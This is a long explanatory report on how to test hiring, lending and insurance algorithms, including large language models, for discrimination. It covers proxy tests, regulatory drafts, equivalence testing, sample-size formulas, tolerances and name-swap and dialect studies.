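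The provider therefore needs a causal diagram, and often equations for the size of each effect. It must assume that no important arrow is missing and that nothing unrecorded affects both ends of an arrow. For instance, a shortage of nurseries might cause career breaks and also lower the ratings of parents who stay at work. A provider that did not record where people lived would wrongly attribute the shortage's effect on ratings to the breaks.

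Causal tests estimate how much of the gap arises through each causal path, which is close to what a court would want to know. But different causal diagrams can fit the same data, so a standard that relied on these tests should require someone other than the provider to review the diagram.

### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado has gone furthest in trying to write a proxy test into regulation. Its 2021 law (Colorado Revised Statutes, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*) defines unfair discrimination to include using outside data or algorithms that correlate with a protected characteristic and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for a group. That outcome must exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

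The last condition lets insurers keep data that predict claims, but the statute does not define a reasonable correlation. JD Supra's *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework* asked how anyone would quantify it. After companies objected that they might lack the tools to test, legislators added that insurers need to test only "to the extent practicable".

The state's insurance regulator proposed an answer for life insurers in September 2023. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, an insurer would:

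1. estimate each applicant's race from their name and address;
2. compare approval rates for Hispanic, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with those for White applicants, with the option to adjust for policy type, amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use;
3. investigate further if a difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points;
4. make a similar comparison of premiums, with a trigger of 5% above the average for all policies;
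5. if either trigger was met, fit one model of its decisions without race and another with it, and compare the weights.

If the weight of any outside data source differed between the two models, the insurer would have to treat that source as unfairly discriminatory and fix the problem immediately. Both models would include traditional factors, such as medical history, but these could not fail the test.

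The five-point trigger gives insurers a clear rule, but it works badly when refusals are rare. If an insurer approved 98% of White applicants and 93.1% of Black applicants, it would refuse Black applicants more than three times as often and could still stop testing.

A deeper flaw in the comparison of weights is that it models the insurer's prices instead of its claims. In the example of the two postcodes, a model of prices gives postcode a weight of 60 whether or not the model includes sex. Postcode therefore passes, even if it predicts claims only because women's costs are higher. The same comparison on claims would have revealed the proxy.

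The test can also flag harmless data. Suppose two racial groups are the same size, and half the applicants in each own a home. Home ownership raises the approval rate from 10% to 50% in the first group and from 50% to 90% in the second, which multiplies the odds of approval by nine in both. If the model leaves out race, the approval rate rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds multiply by only 5.4. The weight on home ownership has changed even though owning a home is equally common in both groups. This is a known property of logistic regression, the method the draft prescribed for approvals, and the draft allowed no margin for it.

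The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the aim of the draft but commented on the test's design. The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version in June 2024, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

The regulator has adopted rules on governance instead. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended them from life insurers to car and health insurers on 15 October 2025. Companies must keep an inventory of their models and outside data, monitor how the models perform, and document any testing that the regulator requires, which it has not yet specified. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the regulator reissued a bulletin on 10 June 2026 that excuses all three kinds of insurer from describing such tests until it specifies them. Almost five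 years after the law passed, Colorado insurers still had no official way to check whether they were meeting their duty not to discriminate by proxy.

### New York's approach

New York's Department of Financial Services set out a procedure with no numerical thresholds in its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, which covers underwriting and pricing. An insurer should first assess whether its use of outside data or AI has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it finds one, it should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that meets its business needs, and document the search.

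The circular lets insurers choose among several measures, including impact ratios and methods for finding which variables drive a disparity. It is guidance on existing law, so the department could issue it without settling the statistical disputes that have delayed Colorado. Insurers can start at once, but two insurers with the same results could reach opposite conclusions, as could two providers under prEN 18283.

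Other states are still working on the question. In December 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) described a proposal that would also require insurers to be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

### If almost everything correlates

The main objection to proxy testing is that almost every useful feature correlates with some protected characteristic. With enough data, even a tiny correlation becomes statistically significant. Chance also produces false positives: among 2,000 unrelated pairs of features and groups, about 100 would appear significant at the usual 5% level. Datta and colleagues accept much of this objection and warn that banning every feature that could help predict a group would rule out most machine-learning models.

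A threshold on influence greatly shortens the list of correlated features a provider must explain, because it excludes those that rarely change a decision. But it could miss a tool that rejected every pregnant applicant, since pregnancy would have an influence of only about 1.5%. The provider should therefore also check how strongly a feature affects the people who have it.

A business justification covers features, such as a nursing licence, that influence a system's output for a good reason. However, someone has to decide which reasons are good, and the answer changes. Datta and colleagues noted in 2017 that US law did not treat voluntary traits such as hairstyle as proxies, even if they correlated closely with race. California banned discrimination based on hairstyles associated with race in 2019, and many other states followed. A justification can also be true but insufficient. For example,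 a career break may predict performance slightly when another feature would predict it just as well with less harm.

### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

A search for alternatives avoids much of the argument about which features are proxies. The provider trains many versions of the tool with different features and settings, then compares their accuracy and gaps between groups. Suppose the current CV tool is 78% accurate with a ten-point gap, and a version without career breaks or employment dates is 77.6% accurate with a four-point gap. The provider then has to explain why 0.4 points of accuracy justify the larger gap, whether or not it accepts that a career break is a proxy. ISO/IEC TS 12791 lists this kind of model selection as a technique but does not require it.

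The search for a less discriminatory alternative also fits the law. In US disparate-impact cases, a claimant can still win against a justified practice by showing that the defendant refused to adopt one. EU courts ask a similar question when they assess whether a practice is necessary.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in January 2025 that its examiners had used open-source software to search for alternatives to some lenders' credit-scoring models. They found versions that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

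Research is mixed on how much reducing bias lowers a system's predictive performance. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021), André Cruz and colleagues searched for fairer model settings using data from a bank's fraud checks and three public datasets. On average, their measure of fairness more than doubled, while predictive performance fell by 6%. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2023), Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues compared 17 methods of reducing bias across eight decision tasks. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced performance in 53%. Both got worse in a quarter of cases. A provider that tries one method and gives up therefore learns little about whether an alternative exists.

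Some of the most encouraging findings would be difficult to use in the EU. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani (2021) equalised results across groups with negligible losses of accuracy in problems from education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. But they did so by setting separate cut-offs for each group, which could amount to direct discrimination under EU law. A provider there would do better to search for one model that applies the same rules to everyone.

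Finding a less discriminatory alternative leaves open how much accuracy a company must give up for it. The US lender Upstart agreed in 2020 to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor the fairness of its lending model. In its final report in 2024, the firm described an impasse over whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory version that was slightly less accurate. A standard could prevent such disputes by requiring the provider to set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy before the search for alternatives begins, as prEN 18283 already does for gaps between groups.

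The standard should also require the provider to test the winning version on a fresh test set. When a provider picks the best of 200 models, part of the winner's small gap is probably luck, and the gap may grow when the tool is used on new applicants. If the standard also requires the provider to log every version it tried, the same check protects against a provider that wants the search to fail.

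## Sample size, tolerances and the burden of proof in bias tests

A test set is a sample of the people a system will assess, so the gap it shows between groups depends partly on chance. If a tool would pass 25% of all future applicants from a group, it would usually pass between 17 and 33 in a random sample of 100. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, split the COMPAS data at random 20 times, trained a model on each split and applied a limit of ten percentage points to the gap in favourable predictions. One small group exceeded the limit in roughly half of the splits, although only the choice of people for training and testing had changed.

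A measured gap therefore needs a margin of error. An employer that counts every decision its tool made last year knows last year's gap exactly, but it still needs a margin to judge how the tool will treat next year's applicants.

### Two tests with opposite starting points

Suppose a tool passes 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 25 of 100 in group B. The pass rates are 30% and 25%, so the impact ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. For two pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and group sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the usual formula for a 90% interval is

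gap ± 1.645 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here the gap is five points and the interval runs from about −2.5 to 12.5 points, so the data are compatible both with a tool that slightly favours group B and with one that seriously disadvantages it.

The ordinary difference test assumes there is no gap, and rejects that assumption only if a gap at least as large as the measured one would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Here chance would produce such a gap more than a quarter of the time, so the test does not detect a gap and the tool passes.

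An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance. A tool passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance in both directions. A tool whose true gap equals the tolerance therefore has at most about a 5% chance of passing. With a tolerance of ten points, this tool does not pass, because the true gap could be as large as 12.5 points.

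If group B also had 1,000 applicants and the same 25% pass rate, the interval would narrow to about 1.7 to 8.3 points, and both results would reverse.

| Test | Starting assumption | 1,000 in group A, 100 in group B | 1,000 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference test | There is no gap | No gap found: passes | Gap found: fails |
| Equivalence test, tolerance of 10 points | The gap is 10 points or more | Not shown to be acceptable | Passes |

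Under the difference test, too little data can harm the people in the small group, because a provider can get an unfair tool through by testing it on few of them. A provider with a lot of data can fail over a trivial gap. Under the equivalence test, too little data makes the provider more likely to fail, which gives it a reason to collect more. Napolitano describes the tests in prEN 18283 as following the equivalence approach, though she names no statistical method or confidence level.

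Equivalence testing comes from drug regulation, where companies use it to show that two versions of a drug act alike. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends it for audits and adds a third verdict. A system passes if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to collecting more data or following a procedure agreed in advance.

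With 100 people in group B and a ten-point tolerance, the tool would pass only if it selected between 28 and 31 of them. It would fail for disadvantaging group B if it selected 13 or fewer, and the result would be inconclusive if it selected 14 to 27. Even a tool that treated both groups identically would pass only about a third of the time.

The main argument against equivalence tests is that they can keep a fair tool off the market. They most affect small providers and tools for specialised jobs with few applicants. But the difference test lets such a tool through without anyone knowing whether it is fair, so it doesn't solve the problem.

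An authority that wants to impose a penalty faces a different burden of proof from a provider seeking approval. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) assume that the gap is within the tolerance and declare a violation only if the data show otherwise. They recommend this test for formal findings, where a false accusation is especially harmful, and a more sensitive one for early warnings, where missing a problem is worse. A tool could therefore fail to win approval under prEN 18283 even though an authority lacks the evidence to prove a violation.

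### Margins for ratios and prices

An equivalence test can also use a ratio, which may change the result. With 1,000 people in each group, the 90% interval for the impact ratio of 0.83 runs from about 0.74 to 0.94, so the tool that passed with a tolerance of ten points has not been shown to satisfy the four-fifths rule. If the pass rates stayed the same, the provider would need about 8,700 people in each group to show that the ratio was above 0.80.

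Prices need a different formula for the margin of error, because the standard one assumes that results vary randomly, while a pricing algorithm always quotes the same price for the same customer. Its prices differ from those predicted by an auditor's simple model because the algorithm is more complicated, so Huang and Hooker calculate the margin from how these differences vary with customers' characteristics. They tested the method on premiums that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted for one standard driver in 923 postal areas. The corrected formula raised or lowered the estimated uncertainty by a factor of up to 2.6. Drivers in mostly minority areas paid $34 to $158 more a year than those in white areas of comparable risk, and every insurer failed the bias test. The insurance industry has disputed the risk data behind such comparisons.

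The correction matters even more for tests that compare a feature's weight with and without the protected characteristic, as Colorado proposed. Auditors usually treat the two weights as independent estimates, which overstates the uncertainty because both come from the same prices. The usual formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. The corrected formula found a statistically significant change in weight for all 34, and for 16 of them the change also exceeded 10% of the original weight. Huang and Hooker chose the 10% minimum themselves. Colorado's draft set no minimum, so with the corrected formula it would have flagged all 34 insurers.

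### How many people a small group needs

A provider can estimate the necessary sample before testing. If the comparison group is very large, a version of Huang and Hooker's formula gives the number of people the small group needs for an 80% chance of passing:

n = 6.2 × p(1 − p) / (tolerance − true gap)²

Here *p* is the pass rate, and the provider has to estimate the true gap from a pilot test. When the true gap is close to zero, the required sample size is somewhat larger than the formula gives, because the test must also rule out an equally large gap in the other direction. The table allows for this and assumes a pass rate of 30%.

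| Tolerance | People needed if there is no true gap | People needed if the true gap is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 180 | 210 |
| 5 points | 720 | 1,440 |
| 3 points | 2,000 | 13,000 |

If both groups are small, each needs about twice as many people. A tool whose true gap equals the tolerance will almost never pass, however many people the provider tests, so the provider has to aim for a gap well below the tolerance.

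The CV tool's bias profile sets a tolerance of five percentage points for qualified disabled applicants. If the pass rate is 80% and there is no true gap, the provider would need about 550 qualified disabled applicants to show that the gap is within this tolerance. If 4% of applicants are disabled and a tenth of those are qualified, a random sample would have to include nearly 140,000 CVs. The provider would have to either seek out disabled applicants or justify a wider tolerance.

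Bias tests in hospitals can also have too few patients to detect real gaps. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' health risks, simulated how often a difference test would detect a true five-point gap in error rates. The test detected it 9% of the time with 500 patients per group, 73% with 8,000 and 88% with 12,000. The median group in the paper's benchmark had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

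### Combining characteristics

Groups shrink quickly when a provider combines characteristics. The earlier example had 2,000 applicants, including 1,000 women, of whom 200 were over 50. If 4% of those 200 were disabled, the test set would include eight disabled women over 50.

A group of 200 is enough to reveal a large gap. The CV tool passes 25% of women over 50 and 45% of men over 50, and the 90% interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 28 points, so the tool would clearly fail a test with a tolerance of ten points. A group of eight would be too small to show that a gap was within any reasonable tolerance.

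A difference test may miss even severe discrimination against a very small group. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a system rejects half of all applicants, the test finds a disadvantage at the 5% level in a group of ten only if at least nine are rejected. If the system rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members for the test to find a disadvantage, even when every member is rejected. With a smaller group, the system is certain to pass, so the provider should not report the result as evidence of fairness.

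Some researchers adjust the bias measure for group size instead, but this can hide large gaps for small groups. One method multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, so a 20-point gap for a group that makes up 1% of applicants counts as 0.2 points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a better measure, called significant excess, which counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. In the example of groups A and B, if the provider uses the 90% interval, the excess is zero with 100 people in group B and about 1.7 points with 1,000.

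This measure is useful for training because it discourages a developer from making a model less accurate to correct gaps that are only noise. But it would be a bad pass mark for a standard, since a provider could bring its average excess close to zero by testing so few people that every interval included zero.

### False alarms in many comparisons

Testing many groups produces false alarms, just as testing many features for proxies does. Suppose a provider runs difference tests at the 5% level on 64 combinations of characteristics, and the tool treats all of them equally. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 96%.

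The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. It prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps harder to find. For the group of 100 in the first example, a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be detected, compared with nine points without the correction. A provider could also abuse the correction by adding irrelevant groups, since each one makes gaps in the other groups harder to detect.

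The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the results from least to most likely to have arisen by chance and compares each with a limit that rises down the list. For 64 groups, the limit is 5%/64 for the first result, twice that for the second, and so on. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5%. Tang and colleagues prove that the method works with their test when the groups do not overlap, so their proof does not cover groups such as "women" and "women over 50".

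Equivalence tests reverse the problem. If a standard requires every group to pass, testing more groups never makes it easier for an unfair tool to pass, so the provider does not need to correct for false passes. But a fair tool becomes more likely to fail for at least one group. With an 80% chance of passing for each of ten groups, it has only about an 11% chance of passing for all ten. Raising that to 80% with a tolerance of five points would take about 1,300 people in each small group instead of 720. This is another reason for a provider to be selective about the combinations it tests.

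### Pooling and shrinkage

A provider that cannot find more people can pool the data it has, for example across years, employers or related groups. Pooling narrows the confidence interval but can hide differences. Suppose a tool passes 45% of 300 applicants with mobility impairments, 25% of 100 deaf applicants and 45% of everyone else. The pooled pass rate for disabled applicants is 40%, only five points below everyone else's, even though the rate for deaf applicants is 20 points below. Pooling across years can also hide differences if the tool or the applicants have changed.

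Statistical shrinkage keeps the groups separate but pulls a small group's result towards a value the analyst expects. Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method of this kind when either group has fewer than 30 people selected or fewer than 30 rejected. Their default assumption has the same effect on the estimated pass rate as adding one selection and one rejection to each group. If two of eight disabled women over 50 pass, the estimate moves from 25% to 30%, but the interval around it is still wide because the provider has so little data.

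Stronger assumptions can decide the result. Suppose the analyst expects these women to pass at the general rate of 45% and gives that expectation the weight of 40 people. The estimate becomes (2 + 18) / (8 + 40), or about 42%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to about three. That figure depends much more on the analyst's expectation that the tool is fair than on the eight women's results. A standard that allows shrinkage should require the provider to fix and justify the assumption in advance and to report the raw counts.

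No remedy will produce a conclusive result for every group. New York City's rules let auditors exclude very small groups, but a standard that puts the burden of proof on the provider should at least require the provider to list them as unresolved.

### Where a tolerance should come from

All these calculations depend on the tolerance, and Mittelstadt lists ambiguous thresholds among the open challenges for equality bodies. A provider can base the tolerance on legal rules of thumb, the harm to those affected, the human process that the system replaces, or the best available alternative.

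Legal rules of thumb are familiar and hard for a provider to manipulate, but they often lose their meaning when applied to a new measure. Ferrara and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule as an example of a 20-point limit on the difference between selection rates. A tool that selected 30% of one group and 11% of another would meet that limit, although its impact ratio is only 0.37. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) takes the reciprocal of four-fifths and uses it as a limit on how much a model's error for a person may increase. The original rule doesn't support that figure because it concerns selection rates, not errors.

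The rule is also losing official support in the United States. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the employee selection guidelines, which contain the rule, "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of federal employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though the commission said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The rule never bound European providers, but they would now find it harder to present it as an accepted benchmark.

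A tolerance based on harm is easier to defend. Suppose the CV tool assesses 20,000 qualified women a year, and the provider decides that no more than 400 of them should lose an interview because of the gap. The tolerance is then two percentage points. The choice of 400 is a value judgement, but an applicant or an inspector can understand it and object to it. The provider should express the limit as the added risk to each person, because the same total would allow a much larger gap for a small group. If only 800 qualified disabled people applied, a limit of 400 lost interviews would allow a gap of 50 percentage points.

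Comparing the tool with the human process shows whether the tool would make matters worse. If recruiters had an eight-point gap with similar applicants, a tool with a 12-point gap would be hard to justify. But an eight-point tolerance would preserve whatever discrimination the recruiters practised, so the human gap is better as an upper limit than as a target.

The best achievable alternative can justify a stricter tolerance. In the earlier search, a version of the CV tool that didn't use career breaks or employment dates had a four-point gap and was only 0.4 points less accurate. Once the provider knows this, it can hardly defend a tolerance of ten points. But a provider that searches badly will find no good alternative and keep its loose tolerance.

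A standard could combine these grounds. The provider would set a limit based on harm, lower it if the human process or a practicable alternative had a smaller gap, and use a legal rule of thumb only as a further check. This would still leave room for judgement, but the provider would have to produce evidence that an inspector could examine.

### Fixing the tolerance before the test

A test's error rates hold only if the provider chooses the tolerance without seeing the result. Huang and Hooker extend this to every choice that could change the verdict, including the protected characteristic, the factors the test adjusts for, the confidence level, the formula for the margin of error and the sample. They also recommend collecting an insurer's quotes within a short period, in case the insurer updates its model, and storing them with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes to the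 quotes.

A provider can still get around these rules by repeating a test in private until the tool passes. If a tool's true gap equals its tolerance, it has about a 5% chance of passing an equivalence test. Over ten attempts on fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. The standard should therefore require the provider to register each test before running it and to report every result.

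Fixing a tolerance early also does not make it strict. A provider that expects to find only 100 people from group B could set its tolerance at 13 points, and the tool in the first example would pass. The provider could also keep the ten-point tolerance and lower the confidence level. A 70% interval for the same data runs from about 0.3 to 9.7 points, so the tool would pass then too. To prevent this, prEN 18283 would need to set a minimum confidence level and bar providers from widening the tolerance because they lack data.

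## Testing language models for bias

The tests described so far need a decision or a number for each person. Many hiring products now use a large language model, a system that learns to write from huge amounts of text. It may summarise a CV, explain why one applicant is stronger than another, or search for candidates and write to them in several steps. Testers have to decide what counts as a result in this text before they can calculate a pass rate.

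### What the standards offer

TS 12791 covers only classification and regression, so it arguably applies to a language model told to answer "interview" or "reject", but not to one that writes a paragraph about each applicant. Even so, it includes one sentence on testing generative AI, which suggests sets of test questions such as BBQ and Winogender, prompts that switch a person's group, and prompts with almost no context, such as "leader". That sentence sets no scores and uses neither "shall" nor "should". The document's requirement to test the whole system as well as the model is more useful, because it would catch bias that comes from a product's instructions or interface.

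According to DIN's summary, prEN 18283 is not limited to any particular type of AI. A provider would therefore choose groups, measures and tolerances for a language model product as it would for any other product. Neither DIN's summary nor Napolitano's account of the draft mentions a method for measuring bias in generated text.

A proposed international standard, numbered 26200, would be more specific. According to ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2026), it would define testing methods and strategies for reducing bias but would not cover proprietary models, which many commercial products use. Its progress is also doubtful. ISO/IEC listed it as a new project proposal in December 2025, but only as a preliminary item by late January 2026. ETUC reported in February that it had been approved as a project, but ISO's June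 list of its AI committee's work does not include it.

Another project, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, is further along, and a working group has drafted it. It will cover how to test these systems, including by deliberately trying to make them fail, and how to interpret the results. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks and contributes to the project, expects it to address what makes a benchmark useful.

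### Question sets such as BBQ

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, has 58,492 questions. They cover nine characteristics and two combinations of characteristics, according to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025). Each question offers three answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown".

A question in this style might describe a 25-year-old and a 68-year-old setting up a printer, then ask who struggled with it. The right answer is "unknown" because the text does not include that information. A second version adds that the 25-year-old kept pressing the wrong button, so the right answer is the 25-year-old. The first version tests whether a model relies on a stereotype when information is missing, and the second tests whether it does so even when the text contradicts the stereotype.

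For the clear questions, *PakBBQ* (2025), a version adapted for Pakistan, gives the bias score as

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

The score runs from −1, when every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, when every one follows it. For ambiguous questions, the tester multiplies the score by the error rate, so that a model that rarely guesses gets a score close to zero. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) writes this version out in counts, which simplify to

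ambiguous score = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers

A model that answers "unknown" to 950 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, follows the stereotype in 40 and goes against it in 10 gets a bias score of 0.03. A model that answers "unknown" to only 500, follows the stereotype in 265 and goes against it in 235 gets the same score, although it guesses ten times as often. A model that picked answers at random would score about zero. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts the test for the Philippines, explains that the developer therefore has to report accuracy next to the bias score.

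The formula is not fully settled. *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German version of BBQ, scores the two types of question separately and warns that using results from one type to score the other can misrepresent a model whose bias differs between them. A standard that names BBQ should therefore also specify the formula.

By 2025, leading models scored too high on BBQ's ambiguous questions for the results to distinguish between them. In its o1 documentation from late 2024, OpenAI reported accuracy of 97% for GPT-4o and 96% for o1 on these questions, and Anthropic reported more than 99% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI's models still differed on the clear questions, where GPT-4o scored 72% and o1 scored 93%, but that difference may reflect reading skill as much as bias. The questions have also been public since 2022, so newer models may have seen them in training.

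A good BBQ score shows that a model rarely chooses a stereotyped answer when the question offers "unknown" as an option. A recruiter who asks for the best five of 200 applicants does not offer that option. BBQ also draws mostly on stereotypes documented in the United States, so researchers have written Pakistani, Philippine and German versions. A provider selling a CV tool in Europe would learn little from BBQ about how the tool treats Roma applicants, for example.

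### Changing only a name or a pronoun

A paired-input test gives the system two versions of the same text that differ only in a clue to someone's group. Winogender, a 2018 set of such sentences, changes a pronoun, such as "she" to "he", and checks whether a model still correctly identifies who it refers to, such as the nurse or the patient. For a CV tool, the tester usually changes the name. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers matching CVs under different names and counted the replies.

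*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested more than a dozen models, using 24,024 pairs of CVs per model for race and 48,048 for sex. It defines the callback gap as the share of CVs that get a "yes" under a White or male name minus the share under a Black or female name.

Pairing makes small gaps much easier to measure, because the two versions have identical qualifications. If *b* CVs pass only under a man's name, *c* pass only under a woman's name, and there are *n* pairs, then the gap and its 90% interval are

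(b − c)/n ± 1.645 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If 400 of 10,000 pairs pass only under the man's name and 300 pass only under the woman's, the gap in pass rates is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. With two separate groups of 10,000 applicants and pass rates near 30%, the margin would be about 1.1 points.

Changing the name on a CV can change many individual decisions even when the overall gap between names is small. Suppose a tester swaps the names and the change seems to affect 700 applicants. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should also run each CV twice under the same name. If 600 decisions change between those two runs, chance explains most of the 700.

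Paired tests also help when there is little data on a small group. A provider with only eight qualified disabled applicants could take thousands of existing CVs and add a line to each that discloses a disability, without asking anyone about their health. In 2024, Kate Glazko and colleagues added disability-related awards and activities to a CV and found that GPT-4 tended to rank it below the same CV without them.

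A pass shows that the clue tested, such as a name, makes little difference to otherwise identical applications. This is good evidence against one kind of direct discrimination, but almost no evidence about indirect discrimination. A CV tool that rejects everyone with a career break would have a gap of exactly zero, because changing the name does not change the break. The result may also depend on which names the tester uses, since they may suggest a social class or an age as well as a sex or ethnic origin. Using the same 20 names thousands of times will make the confidence interval very narrow without removing this problem.

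### Why the studies disagree

Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. These differences would change the chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points at a given cut-off. David Rozado (2025) instead had 22 models choose between a man's and a woman's CV for 70 occupations. The models picked the woman in 56.9% of 30,800 choices.

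Other researchers have not found an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 preplanned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

The way a model gives its judgement probably explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a model gives a CV 80.1 points under a woman's name and 80.0 under a man's. If the pass mark is 70, both pass. If the model has to choose one of the two, it picks the woman every time. Rozado saw this pattern, with a negligible difference between men and women when the models rated each CV separately. Vohra and Ravikiran found that switching between rating and ranking had effects as large as the demographic ones. Testers should therefore use the same method as the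 product.

Measured bias also depends on how a prompt signals a person's group. Across 14.8 million prompts, Tonneau and colleagues found that different clues to the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and could even reverse the direction of the measured bias. Studies that state a person's group outright have often found larger effects than the name-only tests of Vohra and Ravikiran. In a 2024 experiment on mortgage applications that stated race, Donald Bowen and colleagues found that models recommended denying more Black applicants than otherwise identical White applicants, though an instruction to avoid bias removed most of the gap. In medicine, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) collected 1.7 million outputs from nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, varying how the patient was described. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described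 as rich, and recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors considered necessary.

Models can also show bias under realistic instructions that they don't show under simple prompts. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added a description of the employer and told models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points, and warnings against bias that had worked in simpler prompts no longer worked. A provider that tested only for disadvantage to women or minorities would miss this gap. EU equality law also protects men and majority groups, so the test should apply the tolerance in both directions.

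These results concern particular models, prompts and clues, and many of the models are already out of date, so the results do not support a general claim that language models are biased for or against a group in hiring.

### Dialect, schools and hobbies

Removing names does not make a CV anonymous. A women's football team, a religious school or a scholarship for immigrants can reveal a protected characteristic, and so can a year's gap followed by part-time work. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of nine models which found that the prose of CVs still revealed identity after researchers removed identifying details. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from the colleges an applicant had attended.

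The way people write can also reveal their group. In a 2024 study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models matched texts in African American English and Standard American English, without mentioning race. In African American English, for example, "he be working" can mean that he usually works. The models, which included GPT-4, linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 69% of those speakers and 62% of speakers of Standard American English. Training with human feedback made the models more positive when researchers asked about Black people directly, but did not remove the prejudice against the dialect.

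More recent models have shown similar behaviour with other dialects. Minh Duc Bui and colleagues (2025) compared sentences in seven German dialects with standard German versions. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and made decisions that reflected this bias. Explicitly identifying someone as a dialect speaker made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that models' prejudice did not show when race was stated explicitly. Developers may have trained models to avoid expressing prejudice about race but not about regional speech.

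The German result raises the question of which groups a standard should include. A dialect can indicate ethnic origin, which the equality directives cover, but written Bavarian mostly indicates a region. Article 21 of the Charter lists language and social origin, so a provider following prEN 18283 would at least have to consider dialect.

A provider can test for dialect bias by rewriting the cover letters in its test set in the dialect, asking speakers of the dialect to check that the meaning is unchanged, and comparing the decisions. The same method works for schools and hobbies. If replacing a women's football team with a men's team changes who gets an interview, the tool is responding to sex. Replacing the football team with a job in a shop would not show bias, because the job is relevant experience.

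The provider could also have the model extract only job titles, skills and qualifications from each CV and rank applicants on those. This removes most clues from dialect and hobbies, but not from career breaks. The extraction may also work less well on some people's writing, so the provider should compare how often the model misses a real qualification in each group.

### Measuring what the whole product decides

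The third kind of test runs real or realistic applications through the finished product and compares selection and error rates between groups. For a tool that writes about applicants, the provider can count how many from each group reach the shortlist. If recruiters make the shortlist from the tool's summaries, the provider should include them in the test, since TS 12791 requires tests with users where appropriate. Asking another language model to grade the summaries is cheaper, but that model may have the same bias.

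*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites a conference paper on CV summaries whose evaluative language changes with the applicant's name, which makes later hiring decisions unstable. The summaries need separate testing because the final ranking alone would show the effect but not where it started.

Small gaps can also compound. Suppose a recruiting agent searches for candidates, filters them and then decides whom to contact, and women pass each step at 90% of the men's rate. Every step satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the impact ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The provider therefore has to measure from the first pool of candidates to the last decision.

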